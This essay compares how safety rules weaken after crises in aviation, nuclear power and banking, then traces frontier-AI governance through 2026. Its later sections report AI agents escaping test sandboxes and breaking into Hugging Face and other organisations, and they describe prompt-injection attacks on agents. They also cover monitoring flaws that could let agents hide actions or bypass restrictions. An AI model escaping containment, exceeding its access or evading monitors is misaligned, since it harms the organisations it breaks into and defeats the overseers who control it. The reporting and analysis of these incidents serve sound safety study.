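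### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes, partly because the people who design a plane know it best. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing updated its 737 to compete with a new Airbus, adding software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing expanded what the software could do, and it let the software rely on a single sensor. FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification.

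Bad sensor data triggered MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on two flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane for twenty months. It also stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 did the same for the 787.

In December 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law that required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees. The law also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about software like MCAS and called for an expert panel to examine the manufacturers' safety culture.

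Congress relaxed one provision almost at once. The law barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 unless its cockpit had a modern alerting system, which helps pilots work out which of several alarms matters most. The 737 did not have one, and Boeing was still waiting for approval of two new versions. Boeing warned that it might cancel one of them, and at the end of 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for both. One argument for the change was safety, because pilots who switch between versions of the 737 could be confused by different cockpits. Congress also required Boeing to add two other safety features, including to planes already in service.

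On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX several minutes after take-off. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair the previous September, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing could find no record of the job. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

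The 2020 law dealt mainly with how engineers design planes and how the FAA approves the designs, because a bad design had caused the crashes. The missing bolts in the door-plug accident were a manufacturing fault, so the accident is not good evidence that anyone had weakened the 2020 reforms.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAX planes a month and put more inspectors in its factories. In 2025 it began to return powers to Boeing. It renewed Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf for three years starting in June, and at the end of September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the FAA. In October the FAA raised the monthly MAX limit to 42.

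The FAA argued that the change would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the planes being built. That is reasonable, since the bolts went missing long before anyone signed a certificate. But two weeks earlier the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for the kind of interference that the 2020 law was meant to stop. A Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

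Coffee's account therefore fits this case only in part. Boeing is as well organised as any bank, and it got relief from both Congress and the FAA. But the FAA has returned the certificates cautiously, and much of the 2020 law remains in force. People outside the FAA cannot easily tell to what extent Boeing earned its powers back rather than wearing the agency down.

### American reactor rules after Fukushima

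The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a task force within weeks of the Fukushima accident, which made twelve recommendations in July 2011. The most ambitious was to replace the patchwork of American rules on rare, severe events with a single framework. The commissioners rejected it in 2014.

Regulators acted faster on equipment. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power with portable pumps and generators. It also required gauges for the pools that hold used fuel and, at plants with reactors like those at Fukushima, reliable vents to let out steam before pressure can burst the containment. The industry stocked two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, with more equipment that could reach any plant within a day. NRC staff wanted filters on the vents to trap radioactive material, but the commissioners never required them.

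The NRC also told the plants' owners to re-estimate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods. At most plants, at least one new flood estimate was higher than the flood the plant was designed to withstand. Staff then drafted a permanent rule that would have required owners to protect the portable equipment against the newly estimated hazards.

In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to drop a requirement that owners protect emergency pumps and generators against newer, higher estimates of earthquake and flood hazards. The final rule requires protection only against the earthquakes and floods in the plant's existing design basis. The majority thought the NRC could deal with higher hazards plant by plant, and that staff had not justified the cost of a general requirement. Many owners had already voluntarily planned for the higher estimates. But Fukushima flooded because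 the wave was larger than its design basis. Pumps protected only against the old flood estimate may end up under water in a larger flood, when the plant would need them.

Much broader changes followed. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and reconsider its radiation limits. The NRC had until February 2026 to propose the new rules and has until November to finish them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. The plan to cut inspections in 2026 dates from the same period.

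The 2019 vote looks like Coffee's cycle, because the industry opposed the stronger requirement and Fukushima had dropped out of the news. The overhaul fits less well. Nuclear companies wanted faster licensing, but so did many politicians in both parties who hoped for more electricity without carbon emissions. A safeguard can therefore weaken when the public comes to want something else, as well as when it stops paying attention.

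### What kept a safeguard in place

In these three cases, safeguards written into statute usually lasted longer than those left to an agency's discretion. The FAA could let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again without asking anyone, but only Congress could change the requirement that the FAA approve company staff who do certification work on its behalf. Raising the asset threshold for stricter bank oversight took eight years and a large Senate majority.

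A statute is little use, however, if it leaves regulators to write the difficult rules and they don't finish them. Dodd-Frank told regulators to restrict pay that rewards bankers for taking large risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and again in 2016, but by the time Coffee wrote in 2018 they had adopted none, and the project had been quietly dropped without a repeal. A fixed dollar threshold in a statute also becomes stricter over time, because inflation and growth push more banks over it every year. That gives opponents a fair reason to reopen the law, and they may then change more than the threshold. According to Bautzer, banks hope that regulators will tie the next thresholds to economic growth.

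Independent funding can protect an agency from neglect, but it is much less useful against politicians who want the agency gone. NASA's safety staff depended on a budget that shrank for a decade, while the Fed pays its own costs without yearly approval from Congress. The Fed still loosened its rules. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with money from the Fed instead of a yearly vote. That did not protect it from hostile directors, one of whom had called it a "sick, sad joke", and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount it could draw.

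The NTSB has lasted better. It has been independent of the transport department since 1975, and it can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules or fine anyone. Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine dangerous industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They think the NTSB's lack of power helps it, because companies cooperate more readily with investigators who cannot punish them. Since the NTSB does not write the rules, it also has less reason to defend them, and it could name the FAA's failings in the door-plug case. The drawback is that airlines, manufacturers and the FAA can ignore its advice.

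Confidential reporting is meant to find hazards before they cause accidents. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew had narrowly missed the same mountain while flying for another airline, which had warned only its own pilots. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

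Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary scheme. They found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because people don't report mistakes when they expect a fine. Regulators may also prefer not to receive reports that make them look bad.

Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found, in data the FAA already had, more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near the airport.

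Equipment seems to be the hardest safeguard to undo. The NRC's commissioners could weaken the rule on where owners keep their pumps, but the owners had already bought them. NASA never went back to the old booster joint, and Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors. Reversing these changes would cost money and bring little benefit. But people still have to test equipment and keep it within reach. For example, Alyeska's barge for carrying oil boom was empty on the day of the spill.

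Coffee's theory suggests that some of these safeguards lasted because they cost companies little. The NTSB and NASA's reporting scheme cost airlines and manufacturers very little, and a pump is cheap to keep once someone has paid for it. Capital requirements, factory limits and slow licensing cost companies money every day. Perhaps safeguards last mainly when nobody powerful has much reason to remove them, and good design explains little. If so, reformers who have a choice should try to impose the cost at the start, while the alarm lasts, which would favour equipment over yearly spending. INPO, the American utilities' own inspection body, is a partial exception. Its members have paid for it since 1979, but they also fear one another's accidents.

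### The comparison that is missing

Three cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Even if only 37 per cent of safeguards weakened within fifteen years, three chosen at random would all have weakened about one time in twenty. These three were also not chosen at random, because few historians study rules that stay in force for forty years without attracting attention.

The 2018 bank law offers a fairer test, because the Fed kept some standards for banks above $100 billion and dropped most of them for banks just below. Economists can compare how much risk the two groups took afterwards, though failures are too rare to compare directly. Banks may also deliberately stay just under that threshold, which would skew the comparison. The Federal Reserve thinks Silicon Valley Bank might have managed its size or its foreign business to avoid the old rules.

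A better comparison would follow each safeguard from the date it was adopted. Researchers could list every major safety rule that American agencies issued between 1970 and 2000, including those that followed no scare. For each rule they would record its legal form, its yearly cost, who paid and how well its supporters were organised. They would then find out when anyone first weakened it and what evidence they had. If Coffee is right, rules that are expensive for an organised industry should weaken soonest, whatever their legal form. If Wildavsky and Sunstein are right, rules should mostly weaken after new findings that the danger is small. Researchers would also need to check whether accidents became more common afterwards, which would be possible only for hazards with enough accidents to count. The work would be slow, but Peters and Hogwood's count of federal reorganisations shows that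 it is possible.

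## Artificial intelligence from the 2023 warnings to mid-2026

The reforms in banking, aviation and nuclear power all followed a crisis or an accident, but the first alarm about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) came entirely from warnings.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general. A year later Aguirre (2024) wrote on the institute's behalf in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

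The second warning, a single sentence, asked the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The statement did not call for any specific action, so a chief executive could sign it without changing how their company operated.

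In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calls work on these risks "especially urgent". The governments promised to share evidence and develop their own policies, but set no limits on what companies could build.

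The usual response to a safety scare starts with a halt, but AI development did not halt after the 2023 warnings. Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974, but Berg's committee had asked them to put off only two kinds, and many of them depended on public grants. The pause letter asked rival companies to pause work on their next product. There was also no accident for an official inquiry to investigate, so governments had no agreed account of what had gone wrong and no obvious first rule to write.

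Governments and companies did a good deal about AI safety in the three years after the 2023 warnings. Whether their alarm became routine depends on whether "routine" means paying less attention to the dangers or making safety work a regular practice. Governments' attention moved towards economic growth, American officials narrowed the list of dangers they would examine, and one leading company dropped its most demanding safety promise. Over the same period, testing and legal duties grew from almost nothing.

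### The first institutes and the Seoul promises

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute on the last day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives it a wide remit, from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of people losing control of AI completely. The institute would test models before and after release, but it was not a regulator. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

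The United States set up its own institute at about the same time. President Biden had also ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that binding order in January 2025, within fifteen months of its signing.

The companies made their main promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text, commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and check how close its models had come. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

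That last promise resembled the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, but it was conditional and had no date. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

Twenty-seven governments also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping to make biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have been harder for one company to rewrite than thresholds it had set itself.

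### Paris and the two new names

The organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit dropped "safety" from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Its declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), praises the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but contains no shared thresholds. Most of it concerns wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and the needs of developing countries.

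Business Standard reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. By contrast, part of Britain's objection was that the statement did too little to address national security. The missing signatures are therefore poor evidence that both countries had stopped worrying.

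Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Fortune (2025) wrote that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had struck "a very similar note" to the Americans. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". But under the same announcement, the institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit and added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. It kept its research on chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. An associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

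Kyle's announcement does not mention losing control of AI, the extreme risk named in 2023. But AISI still lists research on control, on whether AI systems behave as intended, and on whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight. The British institute therefore kept the most speculative risk on its agenda after its name changed, but dropped bias, which was already harming people.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept voluntary agreements with companies and government testing of their models. It added tests of foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.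 CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The word "demonstrable" matters because nobody can fully demonstrate a loss of control before it happens. A regulator who required nuclear plants to prepare only for demonstrable floods would have rejected the 15.7-metre estimate for Fukushima. The word is also useful, because it keeps a small agency from investigating every imaginable danger.

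Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under a new name. The statement supports both views, because the agency kept testing but also acquired a duty to promote the industry it tests. Japan had put its nuclear regulator in a similar position before Fukushima.

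The focus had also narrowed in another way well before either name change. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that officials and companies focus too much on testing models and too little on how people use them. Some users have come to harm in long conversations with chatbots, and such conversations can wear down a model's safety training. A test that asks a model one dangerous question at a time will miss this. The ferry checklist had the same problem, but the essay recommends studying whole social systems, which would be much harder to turn into a test.

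### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not have adequate protections ready before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

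The levels affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. But eight days earlier it had revised the policy so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic may have been correcting a standard that nobody could meet, or it may have loosened the standard because it was about to apply.

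Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it no longer promised to stop while others carried on. The new version added a public plan for safety work, recommendations for the whole industry, and regular Risk Reports with outside review.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

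The argument may well be right, since a pause by one of several close competitors could achieve little. But it would be just as strong if the models were becoming more dangerous. NIH relaxed its rules on K-12 bacteria after research suggested that they were unlikely to cause an epidemic. Anthropic loosened its standard without giving a comparable finding about its models, and named competition as part of the reason.

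*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original pledge was therefore weaker than many people believed. Anthropic explained the change publicly, and the Seoul text has a similar escape clause. It is less clear that a clause about changing one's "approaches" was meant to cover the promise not to build a model at all.

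OpenAI had already made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks.

Companies can easily rewrite their own policies. After releasing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Companies that revise often can correct mistakes quickly, but outsiders may struggle to tell which promises still hold.

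### What governments and testers built

Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in Europe, California and New York, according to the GovAI analysis. Some procedures that began as voluntary promises therefore became much harder to abandon.

The European Union's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. For the most capable models, developers must assess four dangers: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large cyber-attacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also set an acceptable level of risk in advance and go ahead only if the model stays within it. Europe has thus kept a version of the Seoul promise, though developers still propose their own limits. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

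California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to release a report on each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is much closer to California's.

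Under SB 53, a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change, but the new version can be weaker. The law makes disclosure a legal duty, which should last longer than a company's promise, but leaves the level of safety mostly to the company. A student writes in an opinion column in The Progressive that companies must report a catastrophe but no public body has the power to shut down the system responsible. Even these laws may not last, because in March 2026 the Trump administration urged Congress to override state AI laws.

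Testing also became regular. Companies now routinely publish a report on a model's abilities and safeguards when they release it. In Britain, AISI tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyber-attacks, and in May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. Its continued publication of such results suggests that it has not merely grown used to the danger.

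### Four mechanisms from past disasters

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA and Boeing did. They identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters and find all four in AI development, but their evidence for each is much narrower than their conclusion.

| Mechanism | What they can document | What they infer by analogy |
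|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A few companies compete to lead, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who want caution must now prove that a release is dangerous |
| False assurance from past success | Companies rely on standard tests, which have missed some worrying behaviour | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and complained in public that products came first | Warnings do not reach the people who decide on releases |
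| Weakening of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks | Self-regulation will fail as it did at Boeing |

The claim about the burden of proof is central because where that burden fell was the clearest sign of trouble on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support the claim, three of them published between 2014 and 2018. Those works can explain why a race might make companies careless, but they cannot describe what happens at a release meeting today.

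The resignations are better evidence, though perhaps of production pressure rather than structural secrecy. If a researcher argues with the company's leaders, loses and resigns, the leaders heard the warning. People who leave in protest are also more likely to speak publicly than colleagues who think the company listens.

Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof", and that the same resignations and policy changes could also come from organisations that are learning. They also accept that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Their strongest recent example is the July 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but an escape during testing does not by itself show that standards had been slipping for years.

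The proposed test is more useful than the analogy. Companies that are learning would revise their policies after new safety findings, while companies that are normalising danger would loosen them after competitors' moves. By this test, Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's clause about rivals count towards normalisation, while Anthropic's Risk Reports and its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 count towards learning. A researcher would need to code every revision at every major company, preferably without knowing what competitors had just done. Some events will be hard to classify, since a rival's new model can be both a commercial threat and evidence of a new danger.

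Vaughan's theory also fits version 3.0 less well than it first appears to, because people can loosen a standard under pressure while still recognizing the risk. NASA's engineers came to believe that eroded O-rings were acceptable, but Anthropic announced that it was giving up a promise and did not claim that the danger had gone away.

### Agents that worked last time

Security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument about AI agents, one closer to the O-ring case. Agents are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or running code. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Rehberger had demonstrated many such attacks, including on coding tools in August 2025.

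In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes the main passages of Rehberger's essay. Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable although they know it is not. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they gradually relax or stop human checks of the agent's actions, reasoning that "it worked last time". Willison, a programmer who writes about attacks on AI systems, had been worrying that nobody would care about them until one caused serious financial harm.

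The fault is well documented, and anyone with access to an agent can try to reproduce it. Rehberger's account of why people relax is an inference. A run of good luck may have misled them, or they may find it tedious to approve every step and judge the risk worth taking for a low-value task. Company records of when human checks were removed, and what evidence people had at the time, could help show which explanation is right.

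He is right about the arithmetic, however. Suppose an agent has read 10,000 emails without an incident, but only five contained an attack. As with the foam on the shuttle, the relevant number is five. By the same 95 per cent calculation, that record is consistent with a failure rate per attack of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Even this may be too reassuring, because foam does not study the shuttle and look for a weaker spot.

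### The case that fear turned into procedure

On the most favourable reading, the alarm of 2023 did what a warning should. When Britain founded its institute, the minister responsible wanted to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical". AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes the staff's response to fears about cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control as "let's measure that risk". A government learns more by testing how long a hacking task a model can complete than by signing a sentence about extinction. On this reading, the loss of dramatic language is a sign of progress, as La Porte and Roberts would expect.

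This is convincing about testing but less so about the relaxed commitments, because the tests have not shown that the danger is small. AISI's cyber tests, unlike the research on K-12, gave reason for more concern. Better measurement justifies dropping a safeguard only if the results are reassuring or the safeguard does not work.

A more sceptical group thinks drastic safeguards were never needed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and regard it as a tool that people can control without drastic government intervention. If they are right, the loss of the pause pledge matters little. Their argument is based on how technologies spread through society, so a doubling in what models can do in tests does not directly refute it, though it makes their prediction riskier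 to rely on.

The lack of a catastrophe between 2023 and mid-2026 does little to show which of these views is right. Under the formula used for genetic engineering, three years without a catastrophe would lower an estimated annual risk of 1 in 2 to 1 in 5, but would lower an estimate of 1 in 50 only to 1 in 53. The models of 2026 are also much more capable than those of 2023, which weakens the evidence further.

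Counting the times the procedures changed a decision is a better way to judge them. One example is the protections on Claude Opus 4, which added cost to the release but did not stop it. If tests regularly led companies to delay models, withhold features or pay for stronger security, that would support the favourable reading. If companies mostly published the results and released on schedule, Power's account of paperwork that protects its authors would fit better. Outsiders cannot yet make that count because companies rarely publish the release plans they had before seeing the test results.

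## Artificial intelligence since the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Until the summer of 2026, alarm about frontier AI was based on warnings and laboratory tests. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

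Other companies then disclosed break-ins of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its model Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August and blamed an outside firm's mistake in setting up a test. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

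These incidents fall between an accident and a near miss. They had victims, but the harm was to computer systems, and most people had never heard of the companies affected.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. The Hugging Face breach had already been public for about seven weeks, but *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

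Coxon's resignation was easier to follow than the breach because his warning needed no explanation, while understanding the breach requires some idea of what an agent is and why a company would test one for hacking. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising for its products.

The heads of the leading companies had already given a similar warning in 2023, when they signed a statement about extinction, but people who heard Coxon could now point to something that had happened. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the details of the Hugging Face attack as the reason catastrophic risk caught the public's attention. Those details came out in late August, Coxon resigned within about two weeks, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief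 executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The three events were too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic had already stopped some of their work.

### What the companies stopped

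OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's first halts: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic's later delay affects pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

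| What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs that could execute code or use the internet | Varied by project | Each project had to show that it could run safely under new controls | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
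| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | More evidence, from smaller runs, that the model behaved as intended | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repair the flaws found in testing, improve monitoring and shutdown, and cut off the live internet | OpenAI, using teams of its own agents |
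| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Meet the company's safety standards | OpenAI, with possible review by an internal group and a board committee |
| Anthropic, November: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Enough progress on security and alignment to satisfy the company | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse | Anthropic |

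Anthropic had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills over the summer. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In every row, the company that wanted to restart also decided whether it was safe to do so. By contrast, regulators decided when the 737 MAX could fly again and when Peach Bottom could restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after deciding that it met the conditions for doing so, but did not tell the public about the restart or the conditions until 23 October.

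The companies gave up time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week halt "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 23 per cent of a six-month lead and 12 per cent of a twelve-month one. The 2023 pause letter had produced no halt, and only nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its written pledge to pause.

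The September halt also shows that OpenAI had restarted too soon in August. It strengthened its research environments during the August pause, but on 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that after the July breach the company cut many connections to its training systems but kept some for purposes such as logging. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack the remaining services, they found a weakness in almost every one.

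OpenAI then tightened the condition. Its most capable models now train without live internet access, using a stored copy of web pages instead. OpenAI seems to have learned, but only after a second escape. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI plans to restore access once its safeguards justify it, but has not said what improvement would be enough.

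### Whether the repairs work

OpenAI has published two pieces of evidence that its new monitoring works, both described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One is a replay of the records of the July incident, in which the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the engineers already knew what had happened when they built the system.

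The September escape was a fairer test because nobody had chosen it in advance. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one success, and the report of it comes from the company involved.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the monitoring. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

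OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed.

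METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and the company was expanding it while they worked. Their review is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI had missed before the breach than of its defences in the autumn. Still, they saw the system for themselves, unlike the auditors at Davis-Besse.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, like the Seoul promises of 2024. An outside auditor would be an improvement on those promises, but its value depends largely on what the auditor is allowed to see.

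In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the accord.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
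- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff among the resources the evaluators can use. That is far more than outsiders had before. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four firms seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI early in the conversation.

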